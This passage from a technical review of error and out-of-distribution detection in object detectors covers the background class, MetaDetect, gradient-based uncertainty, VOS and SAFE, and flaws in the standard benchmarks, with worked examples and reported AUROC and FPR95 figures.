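Sharing one covariance matrix makes this worse. Suppose three quarters of the examples are background, as in Girshick's training recipe. The shared variance is then $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 25 = 19$, and the standard deviation is about 4.4. The region at 4 is about 0.9 standard deviations from both averages, so even its distance from "car" no longer looks unusual.

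Nearest-neighbour distance does not require background features to form a single wide cluster, but it still depends on which examples are stored as background. If these include unlabelled deer, a new deer has close neighbours and gets a low out-of-distribution score.

Leaving background out of the calculation creates the opposite problem. The table below compares the energy over all three logits with the energy over the two known classes, using invented logits for the detector that knows only cars and persons.

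| Region | Logits for car, person, background | Energy with background | Energy without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside shape | 2.0, 0.5, 2.2 | -2.89 | -2.20 |
| Mattress | 0, 0, 5 | -5.01 | -0.69 |
| Sky | -1, -1, 6 | -6.00 | 0.31 |

When the score includes the background class, the mattress and the sky both score as more familiar than the roadside shape. When it excludes background, the mattress scores as less familiar than the shape, but the sky scores as even less familiar than the mattress. Any threshold that flags the mattress would therefore also flag the sky, because the score now measures how little a region resembles a car or person, and nearly all of a road image resembles neither.

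### Narrowing the question or changing the training

Most research on unknown objects addresses a narrower question. *VOS* (2022), which introduced a widely used benchmark, covers only objects that the detector has reported and counts one as OOD if its true class is not among the $K$ known classes. It models the features of each known class as a Gaussian but fits no Gaussian to background. Lee and colleagues likewise measure distances only to the known classes. In the one-feature example, the only distance left is 4, from "car", so the monitor can flag the region.

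This definition is sensible for the deer that the detector labels "horse", but it leaves out the mattress. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that an OOD filter acts only after the detector has detected an object. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN made no predictions on 59% of the images in one of the benchmark's test sets, so those images had no detections to score.

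*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* combines such a filter with fine-tuning on OOD examples that lie close to the known classes, so that the detector reports fewer of them. This should remove some false "horse" detections. But if the detector now classifies a deer as background instead of "horse", the deer goes unreported, like the mattress, and a filter on reported boxes can't flag it.

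*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) treats familiar background as part of the known data. It changes the training loss and sets two confidence thresholds, one to separate background from OOD objects and one to separate OOD objects from known ones. This works only if OOD objects score between the two thresholds. A threshold low enough to accept the pedestrian at 0.55 as a known object would also accept the deer that scores 0.70 as a horse.

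Another option is to drop the background class. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) compares a separate background output with training the classifier to give the known classes equal probabilities on background examples, and describes the second approach as more successful in earlier work. With four known classes, a perfectly trained head would assign each a probability of 0.25 on a background region, with an entropy of 1.39 nats. A low maximum probability would then be a clear sign that the region holds no known object. It would still not distinguish a mattress from the sky, because the head is trained to give equal probabilities for both.

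To separate unknown objects from background, the detector needs a way to judge whether a region contains an object. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* uses the RPN's objectness score. During training, it selects proposals with high objectness whose IoU with every labelled object is at most 0.3, and labels them "unknown". The head then learns known classes, unknown objects and background as separate categories. This removes unlabelled objects such as deer and mattresses from the background class only where the RPN scores them highly, and the RPN's training does not reward high scores for such objects.

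### Denouden's two tests

Denouden (2020) took up a different question in *An Application of Out-of-Distribution Detection for Two-Stage Object Detection Networks*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo. Krzysztof Czarnecki, who later co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, supervised it. Denouden's motive was the safety of autonomous vehicles. If a detector could recognise and locate unusual objects on the road, the vehicle could treat them with more caution.

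Denouden adapted several OOD methods from image classification to a two-stage detector and found it hard to define which objects are OOD because the background class varies so much. The methods could still be used to look for errors in the detector's final layers. A foreground test looks for background among the regions that the head assigned to a known class. A background test looks for objects of a known class among the regions that the head assigned to background.

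Ordinary labels determine the right answer in both tests, so no one has to decide whether a mattress belongs to the training distribution. A detector that ignores the mattress has correctly classified it as background, and one that reports it as a car has made an error that the foreground test should detect.

Denouden found that some of the methods detected these errors slightly better than softmax confidence did. The thesis's abstract gives no figures and does not identify the methods, so it supports only the modest conclusion that the scores carried a little information about the head's errors beyond its confidence.

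Even a slight improvement matters, because a monitor based on softmax confidence does little that the detector's own threshold cannot do. Suppose the monitor uses the highest probability among the known classes. In the foreground test, it flags the reported boxes with the lowest confidence, which a higher threshold would have removed. In the background test, it flags the rejected regions with the highest confidence, which a lower threshold would have reported. Such a monitor can still be useful, since it can give a warning without deleting or adding a box. But only a score that ranks the regions differently can separate the false horse at 0.70 from the real pedestrian at 0.55.

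The tests also require a definition of "assigned to background". The roadside shape belongs in the background test if each region is assigned to its most probable class, but in the foreground test if the detector reports every class that scores above 0.3. If the monitor and the detector use different rules, some regions will fall into both tests or neither.

The tests do not cover every error. If the head labels a cow "dog", neither test applies, because the object and the label both belong to known classes. A box around a cat's head is a harder case. If its IoU with the whole cat is below 0.5, PyTorch's training rule counts it as background, so the foreground test should flag it as an error, even though its features may be very close to those of other cats. Neither test can find an object that the RPN never proposed. The background test addresses only one of the five causes of missed objects,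 though it is the most common one on COCO.

### Evidence on the foreground test from LiDAR

Huang and colleagues published detailed figures for a test similar to the foreground test, but they used the PointPillars detector. It finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Unlike Faster R-CNN, PointPillars has no proposal stage, so the figures may not carry over.

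The team inserted objects other than cars, pedestrians and cyclists into scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. The objects came from a simulator or from real recordings. The team kept an object only if the detector reported it with a confidence above 0.3, so each one caused a spurious detection. The monitor then had to separate these detections from detections of real objects in the three classes.

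| Score | AUROC, all inserted objects | AUROC, KITTI background mistaken for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| Predictive entropy | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Normalizing flow | 90.3% | 91.7% |

A normalizing flow is a second network that learns how probable each feature vector is among the training examples. It was the only method in the comparison that beat maximum softmax probability overall, by 0.3 points. This is consistent with the slight gains Denouden found.

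The scores differ more on particular kinds of object than they do on average. The last column covers potted plants, bike racks and signs in KITTI that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians. The flow was almost 9 points better than maximum softmax probability on these, but almost 10 points worse on objects that KITTI labels as ones to ignore. Huang and colleagues suggest that a monitor may need several scores. Their experiment included no unusual members of the known classes, such as an oddly dressed pedestrian, so it doesn't estimate how often the scores would raise false alarms on them.

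### Why the background test is harder

The two tests work on groups of very different sizes. The following numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for one image. Suppose the RPN passes 1,000 proposals to the head. The head assigns 20 to known classes, but 4 of these are background. It assigns the other 980 to background, but 10 of these contain a known object. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the errors in each group and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct cases.

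| | Foreground test | Background test |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 20 | 980 |
| Errors | 4 | 10 |
| Errors flagged | 3.6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0.8 | 48.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 16% |

The background test raises about 58 flags, of which 9 are right. The monitor is equally accurate in both tests, but 970 regions are correctly labelled background, and 5% of 970 is far more than 10. If $q$ is the share of regions that are errors, $d$ the share of errors caught and $a$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

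$$\frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)a}.$$

In the background test, $q$ is about 1%. For half its flags to be right, the monitor could raise at most 9 false alarms on the 970 correct regions, a rate of 0.9%.

The false alarms would probably cluster around objects the detector has already found. For example, many background regions overlap a detected car, but too loosely to count as detections of it. Each contains part of a real car, so a score meant to detect missed cars will tend to flag it. The monitor could remove many of these false alarms by ignoring any flag that overlaps a reported box, but this would also suppress the correct flag on a missed pedestrian who is partly hidden behind a detected one.

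Ten overlooked regions do not necessarily mean 10 missed objects, because several may cover the same car or an object that another box has already detected. Grouping overlapping flags would reduce the number of warnings, but the result would then depend on how the monitor groups them, and a correct group might represent only one car.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Denouden's tests look for errors, whereas OOD scores were designed to find unfamiliar inputs, which only partly overlap with errors. Huang and colleagues divide objects into eight types by whether they belong to a known class, whether the training data represent them, and whether the detector reports them. All the examples below are theirs except the two cars.

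| Object | Reported as a known class | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, familiar | Correct: an ordinary car | Missed: a small, half-hidden car |
| Known class, unfamiliar | Correct: a cyclist with a dog on his back | Missed: a person in a costume |
| Background, familiar | Spurious: a common traffic cone called a pedestrian | Correct: a common bush |
| Background, unfamiliar | Spurious: an uncommon bike rack called a person | Correct: an uncommon goose |

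Two of the four error types involve unfamiliar objects, as do two of the four correct types. If all eight types were equally common, a perfect test of familiarity would detect errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Detectors probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar objects, so a real OOD score should do better than that. But how well it detects errors depends on how strongly errors are linked to unfamiliarity, as well as on how well the score measures familiarity.

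Huang and colleagues count every object as OOD unless it is a familiar member of a known class, a definition under which OOD scores could help detect more errors. The traffic cone is therefore OOD even if the training images contained many cones, and a score that measures distance only to the known classes might find it. They left missed objects to separate research and set aside the bush and the goose because ignoring them does not harm the detector's performance. The small, half-hidden car is in-distribution under either definition.

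The one-feature example shows how the detector can miss such a car. If partial cover gives the car a feature value of 2.2, it is 2.2 standard deviations from the car average and about 1.2 from the background average, so with a limit of 3 it counts as familiar under both classes. With background three times as common as cars, the probability that the region is a car is about 0.23. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 misses it, because the two classes overlap at that point and most regions there are background. Training on more images with the same mix would not change this result.

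This is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when the input itself allows more than one answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. Entropy and maximum softmax probability respond to aleatoric uncertainty and would mark the region at 2.2 as doubtful. Distance scores are meant to detect epistemic uncertainty and would not flag that region. The region at 4 is far from "car", but the head assigns almost all probability to background, so the entropy is close to 0.

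Distance scores can also respond to things other than the object, such as the placement of the box. Lee and colleagues randomly moved the edges of each box, giving an average IoU of 0.64 with the original, and measured how well each score still separated known from unknown objects. The Mahalanobis distance on the head's features lost between 8 and 16 AUROC points, whereas maximum softmax probability lost at most 1.2. A badly placed box around an ordinary car can therefore get a high distance score. This may help a monitor of spurious detections, since a badly placed box is also an error, but the high score is not evidence that the object itself is new.

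## Flagging spurious detections among familiar objects

In the road image, the false "car" box on the shadow has a higher confidence score than the correct box on the bicycle, so a monitor that uses only confidence would rate the false box as more reliable. For familiar scenes like this one, a developer can give the monitor more information by running the detector on labelled images, recording which boxes were wrong and training a small classifier to recognise similar ones.

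Such a classifier is useful only if it beats the detector's own confidence, which is already a fairly good signal. In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) ran Faster R-CNN on 2,500 COCO images and kept the boxes that scored at least 0.5. Confidence alone separated correct boxes from spurious ones with an AUROC of 84.8%.

### Calibration of the confidence

A detector's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the boxes it scores at 0.6 are correct. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) sorted Faster R-CNN's boxes into ten ranges of confidence and compared the average confidence in each range with the share of correct boxes. The average gap was 18 percentage points on COCO, 29 on PASCAL VOC and 13 on KITTI, and the detector was typically overconfident.

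Part of this overconfidence seems to come from the final filtering. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) compared Faster R-CNN's class probabilities before and after the confidence threshold and NMS, on COCO images of giraffes and elephants. The probabilities for both animals were too low before filtering and too high afterward.

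For example, suppose six boxes on one pedestrian and two boxes on separate shadows all have a "person" score of 0.6. Six of the eight boxes (75%) are correct, so 0.6 is too low. NMS reduces the six boxes on the pedestrian to one but keeps both boxes on the shadows, because they don't overlap each other. The score is now too high, since only one of the three remaining boxes is correct.

Calibration also depends on the images. Huseljic and colleagues tested the filtered detections on Open Images, another photo collection. For ten traffic classes, the calibration error of the top probability rose from 0.057 on COCO to 0.135. For giraffes and elephants it fell slightly, from 0.061 to 0.058, and they note that the animals in those photos were larger and easier to detect.

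A developer can correct the scores with labelled data, for example by mapping 0.6 to 0.33 and 0.9 to 0.75. This makes each score more meaningful but does not help to find errors. If higher scores always map to higher scores, the boxes stay in the same order, so the shadow would still rank above the bicycle, and AUROC would not change because it depends only on the order.

### Learning from the boxes that NMS discards

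MetaDetect gets its extra information from the boxes that NMS discards. Schubert and colleagues reasoned that a detection is more likely to be correct if NMS discarded many boxes in its favour. In the road image, the bicycle might have a dozen discarded boxes close to its final box, while the shadow might have only one, loosely overlapping its final box.

For each detection, MetaDetect computes 46 features plus one probability for each of the $C$ known classes. The "group" in the table is the detection together with the boxes that NMS discarded for it.

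| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| Number of boxes in the group | 1 |
| Coordinates and score of the detection | 5 |
| Class probabilities | $C$ |
| Area and perimeter of the detection | 2 |
| IoU with the highest-scored discarded box | 1 |
| Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, score, area and perimeter over the group | 28 |
| The same four statistics for the IoU with the discarded boxes | 4 |
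| Ratios of area to perimeter | 5 |

The monitor then learns from these features in three steps:

1. The developer runs the detector on labelled images, preferably ones it did not train on, and computes the features of every detection.
2. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with an object of its class is at least 0.5, and as spurious otherwise.
3. A gradient boosting model learns to predict this label from the features. It builds small decision trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it, and outputs a probability that the detection is correct.

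At run time, the monitor flags detections with a low probability. It needs no second pass through the detector, so it adds little computation. The rule in step 2 depends only on overlap and class, so a second box on the same object would count as correct, and a monitor trained this way would not learn to flag duplicates.

A second model predicts the IoU itself, so it can give similar values to boxes with IoUs of 0.49 and 0.51, which fit almost equally well but get opposite labels in step 2. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with a score threshold of 0.3, the features explained 62% of the variation in IoU, compared with 57% for confidence alone. On COCO, the figures were 49% and 47%.

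The gains in telling correct boxes from spurious ones were also modest. The table gives the AUROC for Faster R-CNN.

| Dataset | Score threshold | Confidence | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 0.5 | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.3 | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.1 | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| COCO | 0.5 | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| COCO | 0.3 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| COCO | 0.1 | 89.8% | 91.6% |

Both methods improve as the threshold falls, because a lower threshold adds poor boxes that are easy to reject. This also explains the paper's highest AUROC, 99.93% on KITTI with a score threshold of $10^{-12}$, where confidence alone reached 99.82%. Schubert and colleagues warn that their Faster R-CNN may have overfitted KITTI, since they used pretrained weights and evaluated on all the labelled images.

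MetaDetect gained an average of 1.0 AUROC point on Faster R-CNN and 3.7 points on YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, across the nine combinations of dataset and threshold in the paper's tables. The gain may be smaller on Faster R-CNN because the RPN runs its own NMS before the second stage. This removes many near-copies of a box, so the final NMS discards fewer boxes and MetaDetect has less information to use.

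Some of the remaining errors are probably labelling errors. Schubert and colleagues show YOLOv3 detections on KITTI that matched no label, although MetaDetect gave them a high probability of being correct. The boxes did contain objects of the predicted class.

The features also include the box's position in the image. The classifier can therefore learn where one camera's spurious detections tend to occur, and this pattern may not hold for a camera mounted at a different height or angle.

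### Using gradients as a measure of uncertainty

MetaDetect uses only the detector's output boxes, while Riedlinger and colleagues estimate uncertainty from layers inside the network. During training, a loss function measures how far the detector's output is from the label, and its gradient shows how each weight should change to reduce the loss. A large gradient means the weights are a poor fit for that example.

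At run time there is no label, so the method uses the detector's prediction in its place:

$$g = \nabla_w L\big(\hat y(w), \bar y\big).$$

Here $\hat y(w)$ is the output of a network with weights $w$, and $\bar y$ is the predicted label, which the method treats as correct and holds fixed.

For the classification loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_c$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_c$ is 1 for the predicted class $c$ and 0 for the others. Suppose the head detects a car with probabilities of 0.95 for car, 0.01 for person and 0.04 for background. The gradient is then (-0.05, 0.01, 0.04), which has a length of 0.06. For a doubtful pedestrian detection with probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, the gradient is (0.05, -0.45, 0.40), and its length is 0.60, about nine times as large.

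The weights of the head's last layer multiply the feature vector $f$, so for a single region the length of their gradient is

$$\lVert g \rVert = \lVert p - e_c \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert.$$

The size of the gradient in this layer depends only on the class probabilities and the length of the feature vector. A confident mistake, such as the cow that Faster R-CNN labeled "dog" with a score of 0.96, will therefore have a small gradient in this layer unless its feature vector is unusually long. Any further information has to come from earlier layers or from the other parts of the loss.

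The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2023), gives a condition for the method to work in an image classifier. Wrong predictions have larger gradients on average than right ones if and only if gradient size and the model's error rate are positively correlated across inputs. Earlier experiments had found this correlation, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

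A detector needs one more step, because its loss covers all the boxes in an image. If the monitor treated the pedestrian's box as the only true label, the loss would penalise the correct boxes on the car and the bicycle. The method therefore computes the loss only over the box being checked and the neighbours that NMS would discard in favour of it. These neighbours also make the box regression part of the loss useful, because a box compared with itself has no error, while neighbours that place the object's edges differently produce a large one.

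In Faster R-CNN, the method takes gradients from both stages. The RPN has separate losses for objectness and box placement, and the head has separate losses for class and box placement. The method computes the gradient of each loss for two layers, which gives eight gradients per detection. It reduces each gradient to six numbers: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its entries, and two measures of its length. A gradient boosting classifier receives all 48 numbers and learns to separate correct detections from spurious ones, as in MetaDetect.

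Riedlinger and colleagues tested the eight gradients together, so their 2021 experiments don't show what each stage adds. The RPN's gradients may add nothing to the head's. They mentioned that gradients might reveal where in the network uncertainty arises, but did not investigate this.

### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

Dropout sampling and ensembles measure uncertainty by how much several predictions disagree. Dropout sampling repeats part of the computation many times, switching off random features each time, and measures how much each box's scores and coordinates vary. An ensemble runs several separately trained detectors on the same image.

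Riedlinger and colleagues trained one classifier on each source of information and compared the classifiers on the same Faster R-CNN, using 30 dropout samples per image. The table gives each classifier's AUROC.

| Information used | PASCAL VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 93.3% | 91.3% | 97.9% |
| Dropout | 90.0% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| MetaDetect | 94.4% | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| Gradients | 95.9% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
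| Gradients and MetaDetect | 96.8% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

Gradients clearly outperformed confidence on PASCAL VOC, but by only 0.1 points on COCO, which has the most classes. Combining gradients with MetaDetect gained a full point on COCO, so the two methods seem to provide partly different information. Adding dropout as well brought no further improvement.

These figures cover more boxes than a detector would normally report. The team kept every box with a score above 0.01 on COCO and above 0.0001 on the other two datasets, which left about 100 boxes per image, so the results may not apply to a monitor that judges only boxes with a score above 0.3 or 0.5.

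Gradients helped more with predicting IoU. On COCO they explained 50% of its variation, compared with 44% for MetaDetect and 41% for confidence. On PASCAL VOC the figures were 59%, 48% and 40%. A monitor could use the predicted IoU to find boxes that are on the right object but fit it badly.

Dropout did worse than confidence on all three datasets. Riedlinger and colleagues explain that the dropout samples varied widely for almost all boxes except those with very high scores, so the variation did little to separate good boxes from bad ones. The comparison may also put dropout at a disadvantage because, according to the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023), the dropout classifier in the later version received only the standard deviations, not the confidence itself.

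The dropout classifier was much better calibrated than the detector's confidence. On COCO, its average calibration gap was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for confidence, even though its AUROC was lower. Fitting a classifier to labelled detections can correct calibration even when its inputs predict errors poorly, so good calibration does not prove that a monitor can find errors.

Dropout was more useful with YOLOv3. On COCO it reached an AUROC of 89.6%, against 88.1% for gradients and 83.8% for confidence, and adding it to MetaDetect raised the AUROC from 87.2% to 90.9%. Schubert and colleagues had found no benefit from adding dropout to MetaDetect on the same type of detector. They used only 10 dropout samples, but this probably does not explain the difference, since going from 10 samples to 30 raised dropout's AUROC only from 97.4% to 97.6% in a test on KITTI in the *Supplementary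 Material*. The score threshold may matter more, since Schubert and colleagues' tabulated comparisons leave out boxes with scores below 0.1.

Riedlinger and colleagues did not include ensembles in their 2021 experiments but added them in the 2023 version, using five separately trained detectors for YOLOv3. They conclude that gradients perform about as well as the established methods, and that classifiers combining several sources of information do better than those using only one.

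An ensemble is the most expensive option, because five detectors need five training runs and five full passes over each image. Dropout and gradients need only part of the network. For a last layer with $k_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $k_{\text{out}}$ output channels and $h \times w$ positions, one dropout sample takes a number of operations proportional to

$$k_{\text{in}} k_{\text{out}} h w.$$

The gradient for one box takes a number proportional to

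$$k_{\text{out}} h w + k_{\text{in}} k_{\text{out}} (2s+1)^4,$$

where the layer's filters are $2s+1$ positions wide. The gradient does not require every input to be combined with every output at every position, but the monitor needs a separate gradient for each box. Overall, Riedlinger and colleagues estimate that gradients need fewer operations than dropout or, at worst, a similar number. Gradients add some delay, because their computation can start only after the detector has finished its forward pass, whereas dropout samples can run in parallel.

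How useful these classifiers are depends on how much missed detections matter relative to spurious ones. Riedlinger and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on 2,000 KITTI images with 1,152 labelled pedestrians. If the developer accepted at most 50 missed pedestrians, thresholding the confidence left about 1,200 spurious detections. Thresholding the output of the dropout or gradient classifier left 600 to 700, and combining both with MetaDetect left about 450. But if both kinds of error counted equally, thresholding the confidence did slightly better than the classifiers, with about 350 errors in total.

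In these experiments, the researchers tested each classifier on the dataset they had trained it on. Riedlinger and colleagues caution that the method needs extensive testing under changed conditions before anyone relies on it for safety.

### Do spurious detections have unfamiliar features?

The classifiers above need labelled examples of the detector's mistakes. An OOD score could work without them if most mistakes had features unlike those in the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Identification* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues claimed that most false detections do have such features. They presented this as an observation from industrial inspection and gave no count to support it.

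FOOD-ID changes the detector's training so that the features of each class cluster around a few typical vectors. A normalizing flow then learns how likely a feature vector is under each known class. FOOD-ID flags a detection if the most likely class under the flow differs from the detector's predicted class, or if the likelihoods are spread across several classes, as measured by their entropy.

To test the method, Li and colleagues removed all training images that contained any of five PASCAL VOC classes, but kept those classes in the test images. They counted a detection as an error only if it overlapped an object of a different class with an IoU above 0.5. The main comparison therefore left out background errors, loosely placed boxes and duplicates. It also combined wrong labels on familiar objects with labels on objects from the five unseen classes, so the results don't show how well the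 method works on familiar objects alone.

On these errors, FOOD-ID achieved an AUROC of 86.6% with Faster R-CNN, compared with 84.0% for confidence. The improvement was larger when few false alarms were allowed. With false alarms on 5% of the correct detections, FOOD-ID caught 57.7% of the errors, compared with 35.5% for confidence. On the team's own dataset of industrial crack defects, FOOD-ID caught 63.4%, compared with 49.1% for confidence.

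Another of the team's tests includes every type of spurious detection. Before any filtering, 75.9% of Faster R-CNN's detections on PASCAL VOC were correct. After FOOD-ID removed the most suspicious 10%, 79.2% of the rest were correct. So for every 100 detections, FOOD-ID removed about 5.4 of the 24.1 wrong ones and 4.6 correct ones. Removing the 10 detections with the lowest confidence would have caught about 4.8 wrong ones. If most errors had clearly unfamiliar features, far more than half of the detections FOOD-ID flagged should have been errors.

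FOOD-ID works partly as a second classifier that checks the detector's own, like the one Cheng and colleagues added to Faster R-CNN. Its score compares the likelihoods of different classes, so it fails if the flow does not separate the classes. When Li and colleagues trained the flow without class information for FCOS, a one-stage detector, the AUROC fell to 50%. FOOD-ID's success therefore does not establish that the errors it detects lie outside the training distribution.

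Experiments on error classifiers by Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) give some evidence against the claim, at least for wrong labels. Internal features rarely helped to identify classification errors. They should have helped more often if wrongly labelled objects usually had unfamiliar features. However, the experiments mainly used a one-stage detector without FOOD-ID's special training, and that training may make unfamiliar features easier to recognise.

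## Flagging unfamiliar objects that are given a known label

A classifier trained on the detector's past mistakes may not flag the deer that the detector labels "horse" with 0.70 confidence, because deer never appeared among those mistakes. Developers cannot collect examples of every object that might appear on a road, so most monitors for this kind of spurious detection learn what the known classes look like and flag any reported box that looks different.

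### The standard test

Most research on these monitors uses the test introduced with VOS in 2022. A Faster R-CNN trains on PASCAL VOC or on BDD100K, a set of dashboard-camera images with ten classes. It then runs on photographs from COCO and Open Images that supposedly contain no object of a known class. If that is true, every detection in those photographs is an error, whatever it covers. Every detection on test images from the training dataset counts as familiar. The monitor must separate the two groups of detections.

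The test needs no IoU calculation because each image is labeled as a whole. With the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, Lee and colleagues scored 17,155 familiar detections, 1,216 detections on unknown images from COCO, and 2,171 on unknown images from Open Images. With the detector trained on BDD100K, the corresponding counts were 206,339, 2,382, and 1,312. FPR95 is the share of detections on unknown images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar detections.

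### VOS and SAFE

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) changes how the detector trains. It fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each known class and draws samples from the edges of that Gaussian, where real examples are rare. If the "car" feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a sample at 3.5 could serve as an artificial non-car. Because these samples are feature vectors, the developer needs no pictures of unknown objects.

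An additional loss teaches the detector to separate the samples from real objects by their energy $E$. A small learned function $\varphi$ turns the energy into an estimated probability $\sigma(\varphi(E))$ that the features are artificial, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The loss is

$$L = -\operatorname{mean}_v \ln \sigma\big(\varphi(E(v))\big) - \operatorname{mean}_x \ln\big(1 - \sigma(\varphi(E(x)))\big),$$

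where $v$ runs over the artificial vectors and $x$ over real objects. The ordinary classification loss leaves the overall level of the energy free, and this loss fixes it. VOS can still fail on a deer whose features lie well inside the "horse" Gaussian, because none of the samples resemble it.

SAFE, which Wilson, Fischer and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the detector unchanged. It takes features from the backbone layers that react most strongly to unfamiliar inputs, pools them inside each reported box and passes them to a small network, which also trains without unknown objects. The developer slightly alters the pixels of training images in the direction that most disturbs the detector, and the network learns to tell the altered objects from the originals. The method relies on unknown objects disturbing these layers in a similar way.

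Lee and colleagues ran both methods on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, with the training set named first.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, Open Images | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary detector | 57.4%, 83.6% | 59.7%, 82.6% | 60.0%, 77.5% | 56.0%, 79.2% |
| VOS | 46.4%, 89.6% | 54.4%, 85.7% | 45.9%, 86.5% | 37.0%, 88.7% |
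| SAFE | 51.1%, 78.6% | 24.0%, 90.7% | 23.9%, 92.0% | 14.0%, 95.3% |

VOS outperformed plain energy in all four pairings. SAFE did much better than VOS in three of them, but with PASCAL VOC and COCO its AUROC was below the 83.2% that maximum softmax probability achieved. In that pairing, SAFE caught about half of the errors at the 95% limit. Its overall AUROC implies an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for the other half, only slightly better than chance.

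The original SAFE paper reported a larger gain on Open Images, lowering FPR95 from the previous best method's 48.3% to 17.7%. A different backbone may explain why the table shows 24.0% instead.

### Box abstractions and activation patterns

A box-abstraction monitor (BAM) groups the feature vectors of training objects into clusters and stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster, instead of an average and a covariance. These limits form a box in feature space, which is separate from the detector's bounding box in the image. The monitor flags a detection whose features fall outside every stored box. If the cars in one cluster have a first feature between 0 and 2 and a second between 5 and 6, a detection at (1, 7) lies outside that box. The check is fast, but one unusual training car can enlarge a box enough to include unknown objects. Smaller clusters reduce this problem.

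*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared BAM with other scores on a Faster R-CNN that had been fine-tuned to report fewer unknown objects. With the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, BAM's FPR95 was 63.0% on objects similar to the known classes and 47.0% on dissimilar ones. Nearest-neighbour distance did better, at 59.1% and 42.5%. The paper also gives BDD100K figures for Faster R-CNN, but they match those for another detector, RT-DETR, to four decimal places across seven scores, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

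Activation-pattern monitors, which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed in 2019, keep even less information. Many units in a network output either zero or a positive number, so the monitor can record a feature vector as a string of zeros and ones. It stores the strings of training examples and flags an input whose string differs from every stored one in more than a set number of places. With a limit of one, 10110 would pass if the monitor had stored only 10100, but 01001 would not. The strings omit how strongly each unit responds, which may be needed to distinguish a deer from a horse when both activate the same units. Montoya and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did not include such a monitor in their comparisons, so its value for Faster R-CNN remains unclear.

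### Errors in the test images

The standard test depends on the unknown images containing no known objects, but two groups have found known objects in them. Montoya and colleagues inspected the images and found 106 that showed people or parts of people and 142 that showed dining tables, a PASCAL VOC class. Many of the tables could not be found from the labels, which covered only the spoons, glasses and food on top.

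Wu and colleagues searched the Open Images part with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. They found known objects in only 104 of its 1,852 images, but these objects accounted for 12.8% of the detections by their PASCAL VOC model and 13.8% of those by their BDD100K model. The shares are high because a detector is good at finding the classes it knows. A perfect monitor would accept these correct detections, but the test would count each one as a failure. Removing the affected images lowered the measured FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for the PASCAL VOC model and 5.6 for the BDD100K model.

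This limits how much the best published results can still improve. SAFE's FPR95 of 14.0% on BDD100K and Open Images is close to the share of detections that Wu and colleagues attribute to known objects. If a similar share of Faster R-CNN's detections are known objects, much of SAFE's error there may come from the labels.

The opposite error occurs when test images meant to be familiar contain unknown objects. The wide-vocabulary detector found an unknown object in about 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of those in PASCAL VOC. If a monitor correctly flags a camel in a PASCAL VOC image, the flag counts as a false alarm and uses up part of the monitor's 5% allowance. The threshold then has to be more lenient, so the monitor accepts more unknown objects elsewhere.

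Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results without unusual members of the known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. For a YOLO detector, leaving these out lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 53.8% to 44.7%. This helps explain where the errors come from, but the lower figure is a poor guide to performance on the road, where a monitor's false alarms on oddly dressed pedestrians still matter.

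The familiar and unknown images also come from different photo collections, so a score could separate them by lighting or scenery without responding to the object. Lee and colleagues tested their own score for this by placing boxes of the same size where the detector had reported nothing. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes. Theirs stayed within 6 points of that in three pairings but reached 73.5% for PASCAL VOC and Open Images. Some of those boxes may have held unknown objects that the detector ignored, so scenery may not explain all of the excess. They also cite earlier work in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

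### Why a high AUROC can hide ignored objects

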